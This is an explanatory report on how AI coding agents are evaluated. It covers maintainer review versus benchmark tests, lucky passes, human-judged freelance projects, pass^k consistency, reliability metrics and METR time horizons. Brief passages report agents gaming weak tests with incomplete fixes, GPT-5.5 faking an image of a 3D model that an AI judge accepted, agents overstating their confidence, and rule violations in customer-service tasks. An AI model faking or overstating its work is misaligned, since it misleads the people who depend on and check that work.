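The 68% human baseline is also uncertain because it is based on only 47 changes. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't account for this uncertainty. The adjusted rate of 50% in the example above could therefore be anywhere from 42% to 62%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, since these were already in their projects. That would have raised the baseline and made the gap look larger than it is.

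METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of mergeable work. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise after reading the maintainer's comments, and better prompting might fix many of the code quality problems. The study tested one harness on small tasks (the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average), and the maintainers had no automated checks to help them. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and current models may do much better.

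It is unclear whether the gap is growing. In METR's data, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but this difference has weak statistical support and mostly disappears when comparing only models that were the best of their time.

### Passes by a lucky or wasteful route

The hidden tests check only the final code. In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied how agents arrived at that code. They collected 2,614 runs on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using eight models in the same harness, and labelled every step as exploring, editing, checking or bookkeeping. For the 47 tasks with enough successful runs, they merged several of those runs into a branching map of routes known to work. They then scored each run from 0 to 100 against a map built from other runs, based on how much of a known route it covered and how orderly its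 progress was.

Of the 1,136 passing runs on these tasks, 20.2% were "Ideal", 69.1% were "Solid" and 10.7% were what Sahoo and colleagues call a "Lucky Pass". The 122 lucky passes were of five types:

| Type of lucky pass | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | The agent repeated similar attempts until one worked |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | A partial fix passed because the tests had gaps |
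| Minimal and unverified | 19 | The agent made a short edit and never checked it |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | The agent took an unusual route that was sound |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | The agent wandered through the code for a long time |

"Lucky" is a poor name for some of these runs. The only thing wrong with the 15 divergent runs was that they differed from the others. A brute-force run can end in good code, and whoever merges it loses only the extra time and tokens. The incomplete implementations, 3.6% of all passes, matter most for the meaning of a benchmark score because the grader accepted unfinished work. That share is far below the half that METR's maintainers would have sent back, but a map of successful runs can't reveal a fault that all of them share, and it doesn't measure code quality as maintainers judge it.

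The share of passes that were lucky varied widely between models. It was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 18.7% for its successor, Opus 4.6, and 23.2% for GPT-4.1. When Sahoo and colleagues ranked the models by the quality of their passing runs, GPT-4o moved from last place to third, although it had solved only 35% of the tasks. They therefore offer the quality score as a supplement to the pass rate. It helps when choosing between two agents with similar pass rates or selecting runs to train a new model.

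### Paid projects with human judges

Human judges can assess things that no test covers, but they cost much more. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, uses them to assess agents on freelance work. It contains 240 projects, nearly all of which freelancers had already completed. Each includes the original brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

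Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The agent's "automation rate" is the share of projects it wins or ties. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of a professional standard.

The index is useful here because its grading contrasts with that of coding benchmarks. Most of its projects are in fields such as design, architecture, video and audio, and it leaves out back-end programming because the judges could not easily assess it on a web page. In October 2025, the best agents were resolving more than 70% of SWE-bench Verified, but the best automation rate on the index was 2.5%, or about six projects. The tasks and the grading standard each account for much of that gap. Nearly 18% of the agents' submissions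 included corrupted files, and 36% were incomplete.

The rate has since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 that November. Part of the increase up to July came from a better setup. The agents had a full desktop with over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out.

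Mazeika and colleagues report that their judges agreed 94.4% of the time. Agreement was easier when almost all of the agents' work failed, and they expect it to fall as the work improves. At a success rate of 41.3%, many more of the decisions are likely to be close.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human judges with an AI agent, which opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. The Center tuned the agent on four older models until its overall pass rate matched the human one. On two newer models, its pass rates were more than double the human rates, at 17.9% versus 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% versus 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. By the formula above, accepting about 12% of unacceptable work is enough to produce this gap, because nearly all the work is unacceptable when the true pass rate is this low. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to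 fake a picture of a 3D model, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D model itself.

The episode also shows that an error rate measured on one generation of models may not hold for the next. The automated judge had wrongly accepted almost nothing from the older models, or at least no more than it had wrongly rejected.

### The case for benchmarks as rankings

A benchmark can misstate how often models succeed and still rank them correctly. In the formula, a better agent always gets a higher expected score if the grader's error rates, a and b, are the same for every agent and add up to less than 1. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge overstated the new models' success by a factor of two or three, but its ranking of the models correlated at 0.90 with the human ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement. METR also says that its results are no reason to stop using benchmarks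 to compare models. Automated tests can grade hundreds of tasks for every new model, which four maintainers could not do.

This defence works best when the differences are large. A model that scores 80% on SWE-bench Pro is almost certainly better at this kind of work than one that scores 23%, even though some tasks are broken. The defence is much weaker for two models a few points apart near the top, where the result may depend on which broken tasks each happened to pass. Both models also need the same harness, task list and token limits. For this reason, Epoch AI leaves its results from before the February 2026 upgrade out of its main chart.

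The assumption of equal errors can also fail. In METR's sample, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 did almost equally well on the hidden tests, with 61 and 60 passing changes in the review. But the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than the Anthropic models'. A team choosing between the two by test results would have missed that difference.

A correct ranking also doesn't show whether the best model is good enough for a given job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the available marks. The scoring gave partial credit, so work that earned two-thirds of the marks may still be unusable. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and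 GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with six models, including the top two on Epoch AI's overall capabilities index, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

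## Consistency over repeated runs

A benchmark score usually comes from one run per task. If the same agent runs again with nothing changed, it will pass some tasks it failed before and fail some it passed. The overall score may hardly change, so it doesn't show whether the agent fails at random or always on the same tasks.

### pass@k and pass^k

pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, has a stricter counterpart called pass^k, which is the chance that all k succeed. The standard estimate of pass@k comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's first Codex model. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, added pass^k for work such as customer service, where a company needs the agent to succeed every time.

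If an agent succeeds in c of n runs on a task, the estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. The fraction in the pass@k formula is the share of picks that contain only failures, and the fraction in the pass^k formula is the share that contain only successes. A benchmark's pass@k or pass^k is the average over its tasks.

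Suppose an agent succeeds in three of five runs. The five runs form ten possible pairs. Three pairs contain two successes and one contains two failures, so pass^2 is 30% and pass@2 is 90%. Calculating from the observed success rate of 60% instead gives 0.6², or 36%, for pass^2 and 1 − 0.4², or 84%, for pass@2. On average, this method overestimates pass^k and underestimates pass@k, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* reports that the error in pass@k doesn't fully disappear even when the number of runs is more than five times k.

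Both estimates require separate attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises using the number of test cases in a single submission as n. Twenty tests of one change still cover only one attempt, and they give no information about what a second attempt would produce.

### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents each succeed in 70% of their runs on a large benchmark. The erratic agent has an independent 70% chance of success on every run of every task. The steady agent always solves the same 70% of the tasks and never solves the others.

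| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds (pass@1) | 70% | 70% |
| At least one of five runs succeeds (pass@5) | 99.8% | 70% |
| All five runs succeed (pass^5) | 16.8% | 70% |
| One run each on five different random tasks, all succeed | 16.8% | 16.8% |

The bottom row matters because companies rarely give an agent the same task five times. The two agents fail equally often on a stream of new tasks, so pass^5 is not the chance that an agent will complete its next five tasks.

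The steady agent is still easier to deploy, because users can better predict its results from past runs. If it always fails at database migrations, users can learn this after a few attempts, give migrations to people, and trust the agent with the rest. Its failures are also easier to fix, because a developer who changes its instructions and reruns a failed task can tell from one run whether the change worked. With the erratic agent, a pass after the change may just be luck. Users also can't bring its failure rate below 30% by choosing its tasks, so someone has to check all its work.

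This advantage depends on the failures having something recognisable in common. The Answer.AI team tried Devin on 20 tasks and could find no pattern in which ones it completed. An agent like that is hard to deploy even if it would fail the same tasks on a second run.

The comparison would reverse if a company could automatically recognise correct work. It could then run the erratic agent up to five times per task and get a correct result 99.8% of the time, while rerunning the steady agent would not help. But a company building a new feature doesn't have a benchmark's hidden tests. If its own checks pass all correct work and 20% of wrong work, and it keeps the first attempt that passes, about 8% of the changes it keeps will be wrong, however many attempts it allows. pass@k describes what a company can get from an agent only if the company can identify the successful run.

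### Repeated runs on coding benchmarks

Real coding agents fall between these two extremes. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) reports five runs of its bug-fixing agent on 50 issues from SWE-bench Pro. The agent resolved 54.0% of the issues on average and 70.0% in at least one run. An erratic agent with the same average would have resolved 98% at least once. Most of the agent's failures came from the 30% of issues it never resolved, but it also failed in about a quarter of its runs on the others. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), another coding benchmark, models' pass^3 scores were one-third to one-half of their pass@3 scores.

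Sun and Hansen (2026) run every agent in *BC-Bench* five times on the whole benchmark and report pass^5, along with a confidence interval and the average run time. The benchmark has 101 bugs from Business Central, Microsoft's business-management software for smaller companies, which is written in a specialised language called AL. Its grading follows SWE-bench. Sun and Hansen leave out pass@k because they think engineers care whether an agent works when asked, not whether one of many retries succeeds.

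The right-hand column below is not in their paper. It gives the pass^5 that an erratic agent with the same mean would have.

| Harness and model | Mean score (95% interval) | pass^5 | Time per run | pass^5 if erratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.5% (65.7–71.3%) | 49.5% | 284 s | 15% |
| GitHub Copilot, Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.1% (62.6–67.6%) | 50.5% | 314 s | 12% |
| GitHub Copilot, GPT-5.2-Codex | 60.8% (59.4–62.2%) | 49.5% | 196 s | 8% |
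| GitHub Copilot, Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.8% (58.3–61.3%) | 38.6% | 172 s | 8% |
| GitHub Copilot, GPT-5.3-Codex | 55.8% (54.3–57.3%) | 37.6% | 106 s | 5% |
| GitHub Copilot, GPT-4.1 | 16.6% (15.6–17.2%) | 5.0% | 256 s | 0.01% |

A steady agent's pass^5 would equal its mean score. All of these agents except GPT-4.1 are closer to steady than to erratic. Even so, agents with similar means can differ in consistency. GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 are one point apart on the mean, but GPT-5.2-Codex solved 50 of the 101 bugs every time, compared with 39 for Opus 4.5. (Sun and Hansen tested the two models on the same tasks but with slightly different releases of Copilot.) Run time also matters. GPT-5.3-Codex took a third as long as Opus 4.6 in the same harness, but it solved 38 bugs every time, while Opus 4.6 solved 51.

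Sun and Hansen calculate their confidence intervals by resampling the scores from the five runs, so the intervals reflect how much the score would vary if someone repeated the same 101 tasks, but not how much it would vary with different tasks. If we treat the 101 bugs as a random sample of similar bugs, the margin for Copilot with Opus 4.6 grows from about 2.5 points either way to between 7 and 9.

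Sun and Hansen also examined that agent's 176 failed runs, which came from 50 bugs. On 22 of these bugs, the agent at least once edited the right part of the code but made the wrong fix. It made this kind of error in all five runs on ten of the 22, and on two it submitted exactly the same wrong change five times. For these two bugs, comparing the answers from repeated runs would have suggested that the change was right. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes the same problem in other coding agents, whose failures can be "confident, consistent, and silent".

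Five runs are enough to reveal inconsistency but often too few to separate two good agents. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites measurements by Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran six agent setups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. They calculated that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of the full benchmark and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that models swapped places in the ranking 29.3% of the time when they ran each question on a question-answering benchmark only once.

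### The Princeton reliability metrics

pass^k covers only whether runs succeed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a broader set of measures. They studied how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries define reliability, and arrived at four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They divide these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, with 1 the best.

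| Dimension | Metric | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference in how often two runs use each type of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps to edit to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average relative variation in cost, time and so on |
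| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected faults ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio, with reformatted data and renamed tool settings |
| | Prompt | The same ratio, with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − Σ (n_b/N) × \|success rate in band b − average confidence in band b\| |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
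| | Brier score | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for success, 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the violations that occur |

In the calibration formula, n_b is the number of tasks whose confidence falls in band b, and N is the total number of tasks. Princeton's *Methodology* page specifies ten equal-width bands, and half credit for ties when calculating discrimination.

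The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score used as the overall predictability score. Safety is left out of the average because averaging could hide the catastrophic behavior of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1%.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from March 2024 to May 2026. They ran each task five times under normal conditions. They then repeated the tasks with five rewordings of the instructions, with changes to data formats and tool settings, and with faults such as timeouts and server errors injected into 20% of tool calls. Where the model allowed it, they turned off random sampling, which they say may make the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

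Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, and neither is a coding benchmark. GAIA has 165 general questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its airline tasks after other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. An agent can run code to answer a GAIA question, but it never has to change an existing codebase. The formulas work equally well for coding agents, but the scores don't apply to coding tasks.

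### Full marks for an agent that always fails

Over five runs, the outcome consistency formula gives a task one of three scores:

| Successful runs out of five | p | (2p − 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 100% or 0% | 1.00 |
| 4 or 1 | 80% or 20% | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 60% or 40% | 0.04 |

The steady agent from the earlier example scores 1. The erratic agent, with p at 70% on every task, scores 0.4², or 0.16. (With only five runs it would score about 0.33 on average, because on some tasks all five runs would have the same result by chance.) But an agent that fails every task in every run also scores 1, as Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public dashboard, acknowledges. The least accurate agent on the dashboard solves 16.7% of the tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while an agent that solves 71.1% scores 0.71.

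In *SWE-NFI* (2026), a benchmark on improving code without changing what it does, one coding agent built on GPT-4.1 had an overall improvement score of exactly 0.0 in all five runs.

Rabanser and colleagues designed the metric to separate consistency from capability, so an agent that always fails still counts as consistent. The metric is therefore only meaningful alongside the success rate. An agent that always fails has a pass^k of zero, but pass^k mixes the two properties, so a low score can mean either an inconsistent agent or a weak one.

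Older figures for this metric should be read with care because the preprint's formula gave a score of zero to every task without a unanimous result, so four successes out of five counted the same as an even split. The final version corrects the mistake, but the *Methodology* page still shows the old formula.

### Faults and rewording

Most of the 15 models scored close to 1 for robustness to faults, and few scored below 0.90. An agent would score 0.90 if its accuracy fell from 80% to 72% when calls failed.

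However, the test was milder than a 20% fault rate suggests. In Rabanser and colleagues' published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, of cases. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, only about 2% of calls returned an error to the agent.

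Rewording the instructions did more damage. GPT-4o wrote versions of each instruction that kept its meaning but imitated casual typing, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. Most recent models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's small set of valid actions limits the effect of a misreading, whereas a GAIA agent that misreads a question may start an entirely different web search. Coding agents may be closer to the GAIA case, since a large codebase also offers many wrong places to start, but these experiments can't confirm that.

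### Confidence and success

To measure predictability, Rabanser and colleagues had each model rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. Calibration and discrimination test different things about these ratings. Take an agent that succeeds on 70 of 100 tasks:

| Confidence the agent reports | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every task | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
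| 100% on every task | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 100% on its successes, 60% on its failures | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

An agent that reports 70% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone find the 30 failures. Its discrimination is 0.50, the same as random ratings would get. The agent in the bottom row is far too confident about its failures, but a reviewer who checked everything rated below 100% would catch them all. Discrimination is therefore more useful than calibration for deciding which changes to accept without review.

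Calibration improved noticeably in the newer models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stayed flat or got worse on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, most models' ratings picked out the successes no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

The Brier scores on the dashboard are also less impressive than they look. The agent with the highest accuracy, 80.0%, has a Brier score of 0.81. It would have scored better, at 0.84, if it had reported 80% confidence on every task.

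*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) provides some evidence from coding too. It tested three models on 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, and all three overestimated their success after the runs. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted success on 73% of tasks on average when 35% had succeeded, Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% when 22% had, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% when 27% had.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found the opposite error, underconfidence. They applied several of the Princeton metrics to CORE-Bench, where agents get the code from published papers running and reproduce the results. Five OpenAI models in the Codex harness succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32.1%. Their confidence was lower when they had encountered more error messages, but the number of error messages was unrelated to success. No model's confidence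 ratings separated its successes from its failures better than chance, though this is hard to measure precisely with so few failures.

The agents were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from their confidence ratings would not correct them. A team that wants to use the ratings would have to compare them with results on its own work.

An agent that could better tell when it was likely to fail could stop and hand the task to a person. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that stopping in this way should count as reliable behaviour when the agent lacks the information to finish. Most coding benchmarks mark it as a failure, the same as submitting wrong code.

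### The gap between accuracy and reliability

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months in which accuracy rose rapidly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to use the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. Safety improved more clearly, and the newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. However, GPT-4o judged the violations and could have made mistakes.

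The apparent size of the reliability gains depends partly on the scale. Across the dashboard's 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. But the most reliable agent falls 0.13 short of a perfect score, less than half the 0.31 shortfall of the least reliable. In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because accuracy is improving faster. Extending the straight-line trend would bring agents to full reliability in three years, but they don't expect that, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

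The choice of weights also affects the overall score. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, pointed out that a bank and a research assistant would need different weights, and that the twelve metrics may overlap and count the same property twice.

### Whether capability makes reliability scores redundant

A more basic objection is that sufficiently capable agents will be reliable anyway. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can correctly report 100% confidence every time. On this view, developers should work on accuracy, and separate reliability scores add little.

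The dashboard gives the objection some support. Across its 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92, so a ranking by reliability would look much like a ranking by accuracy. Part of this correlation comes from the formulas. If an agent always reports 100% confidence, its Brier score equals its accuracy, so an increase in accuracy directly raises "reliability". The correlation between accuracy and the consistency score is much weaker, at about 0.54. On CORE-Bench, Nadgir and colleagues found that the most accurate of their five agents was also the most consistent, in both results and token use.

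Rabanser and colleagues reply that the objection is correct only at perfect accuracy. Current agents are far from that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep replacing solved benchmarks with harder ones. Below that level, two agents with equal accuracy can differ in ways that matter to users. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that users can learn to avoid, while another fails on different tasks each time. The 11-bug difference between GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 on BC-Bench is an example from software engineering.

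The reply is most convincing for predictability. On CORE-Bench, more capable agents were more consistent, but even when 93% of runs succeeded, the agents' confidence ratings did not help identify the failures. The objection is stronger for consistency, where publishing pass^k next to the mean score may be enough for most purposes.

If an agent is accurate enough, its remaining failures may stop mattering. A company might tolerate a 1% failure rate, for example, even if the failures are completely unpredictable. In their blog post, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the success rate needed for high-stakes work without supervision at 99.9% to 99.999%, and doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. Current benchmarks are too small to show whether an agent has reached it. If an agent passed all 505 runs of BC-Bench, and the runs were independent, we could be 95% confident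 only that its success rate on those tasks was above 99.4%. Establishing 99.9% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

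## Task length and the level of reliability

A success rate depends on the mix of tasks in the test, and agents generally do worse on tasks that take people longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure that accounts for task length. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human expert time, at which a fitted curve predicts a 50% success rate. The 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which the curve predicts an 80% success rate.

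### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.
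2. The agent attempts each task several times, usually six or eight. A program marks each run as a pass or a fail, and people review runs in which the agent may have cheated.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones, to the agent's results against the logarithm of task length. Tasks that closely resemble each other count for less.
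4. METR reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

If t is the length of a task, the curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of 2.5 hours if β is 1, but only one hour if β is 0.6. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot on the shorter tasks that a company would be more willing to hand over.

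### What a ten-hour horizon means

An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours fails about half the time on tasks that take a human ten hours. The horizon does not measure how long the agent itself works, and agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a human would.

METR suggests thinking of its two-hour tasks as work that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An engineer who already knows the codebase might need much less time. The tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check, unlike most paid work.

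An agent's chance of success also varies between ten-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, either all the runs succeeded or all of them failed. The figure would have been about 60% if task length alone determined the chance of success and runs were independent. Most agents are closer to the steady agent in the earlier example than to the erratic one, so a team may be able to learn which ten-hour tasks its agent can do.

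Thomas Kwa of METR, a main author on the original paper, also warns against assuming that an agent can take over every task shorter than its horizon. Some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, particularly when the result is hard to check. Doubling the horizon doesn't halve the human work, because the remaining failures tend to be harder to sort out.

### From 50% to 99%

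The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model of how reliability falls with length. Suppose that an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal error in every minute of human work that a task contains. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon h as its half-life:

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that succeeds 50% of the time on ten-hour tasks would succeed 25% of the time on twenty-hour tasks and 71% of the time on five-hour tasks. If h is the 50% horizon, the horizon at success rate p is h × log₂(1/p), so the 80% horizon is 0.32h and the 99% horizon is 0.0145h.

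The following table compares this model with METR's logistic curve for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Logistic, β = 1 | Logistic, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 2.5 hours | 1 hour |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 1.1 hours | 15 minutes |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 6.1 minutes | 17 seconds |

It is uncertain how well Ord's constant-failure model fits. Alexander Barry of METR tested about a dozen curves by leaving out groups of similar tasks and predicting the results on them. One was the Weibull survival curve, which extends Ord's model by letting the failure rate rise or fall during a task. It did about as well as METR's logistic curve, so survival curves are a reasonable way to model failure.

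The assumption of a constant failure rate looks weaker. METR's logistic fit gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, a ratio of about 0.1, where the constant-failure model gives 0.32. The logistic fit probably exaggerates the difference, since other reasonable curves raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. But GPT-5's results also suggest that the rate isn't constant. An agent that always fails some two-hour tasks and always passes others is not making random errors at a steady rate. Its success rate falls quickly at first, as the tasks it can't do drop out, and then more slowly.

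The 99% horizon, in the bottom row of the table, matters most for unsupervised work and is the least certain. For the same agent, it is either nearly nine minutes or 17 seconds, depending on the curve. Kwa estimates that measuring it well enough to settle this would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. An agent with a 99% success rate would fail only about three of those 300, and if the tasks were too similar, they might not include the kind that the agent fails in real use. METR's whole suite had only about 170 tasks when Kwa made this estimate.

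The share of wrongly marked or unfair tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% of the tasks in every band were flawed in this way, no agent could score above 98%, and the estimated 99% horizon of every model would be zero. The audits of SWE-bench found flaws in a much larger share of its tasks. METR expects 99% horizons to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at similar rates to each other. A company could use that rate to judge how fast reliability is improving, but not how long a task it can safely hand over now.

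### How firm the estimates are

METR's intervals for recent models are very wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The main reason is a shortage of long tasks. The suite used for that estimate, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), has 228 tasks, of which 31 are eight hours or longer. METR timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. It later warned that measurements above 16 hours on this suite were unreliable.

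Small choices can also change the estimate. When Barry left out the tasks that METR had published, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because of a handful of machine-learning optimisation tasks that the model did unusually well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the published tasks.

In another experiment, Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This strictly improved its results, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve has only two parameters, and a failure on a very easy task changes it a lot. Such a failure makes the curve slope more gently, which also raises its predictions for long tasks. Removing the failures made the curve steeper and lowered those predictions.

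The human times are another source of error. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks listed as the longest probably include many whose length was overestimated by chance. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

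*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) found an error in the other direction. METR's task lengths leave out failed human attempts, but someone who gives up after six hours would probably need more than six hours to finish the task. Counting these attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa left them out on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. ErnestScribbler also calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

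The growth rate is much more robust than the horizons themselves. Their doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. However, METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, whose fast times would make those tasks look shorter than they are. This bias could affect the growth rate, and it hasn't been tested.

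A new set of tasks can make a larger difference. When METR moved to its 228-task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR suspects that the new tasks had a slightly different spread of difficulty. Anyone comparing two horizons should therefore check that they come from the same suite.

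### Whether human time measures difficulty for an agent

Nguyen and Fithian examined a more basic assumption of METR's curve, that each doubling of human time is an equal step in difficulty. They replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible one, shared by all the models, and estimated its shape from the data.

The relationship was close to a straight line over most of the range, but it was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for the models than a two-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible version predicted held-out results better on all 12 measures, though much of the gain came from older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two versions nearly coincide for the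 strongest models.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute METR's trend. When they estimated each model's general ability at the tasks without converting it into human time, the results lined up almost exactly with METR's published horizons. METR's chart may be a good measure of software ability even where the conversion into hours is poor. But the relationship between ability and human time may not stay straight beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in their data. If it has another flat stretch there, horizons could grow from weeks to months with little real improvement.

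Outside software, the time a task takes a human can be a much worse guide to whether an agent will succeed. Kwa reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because of poor perception. Within software, a model's success on OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark of freelance jobs had no correlation with a job's price, which should roughly track the hours it takes.

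### METR's update of November 2026

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite has more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one.

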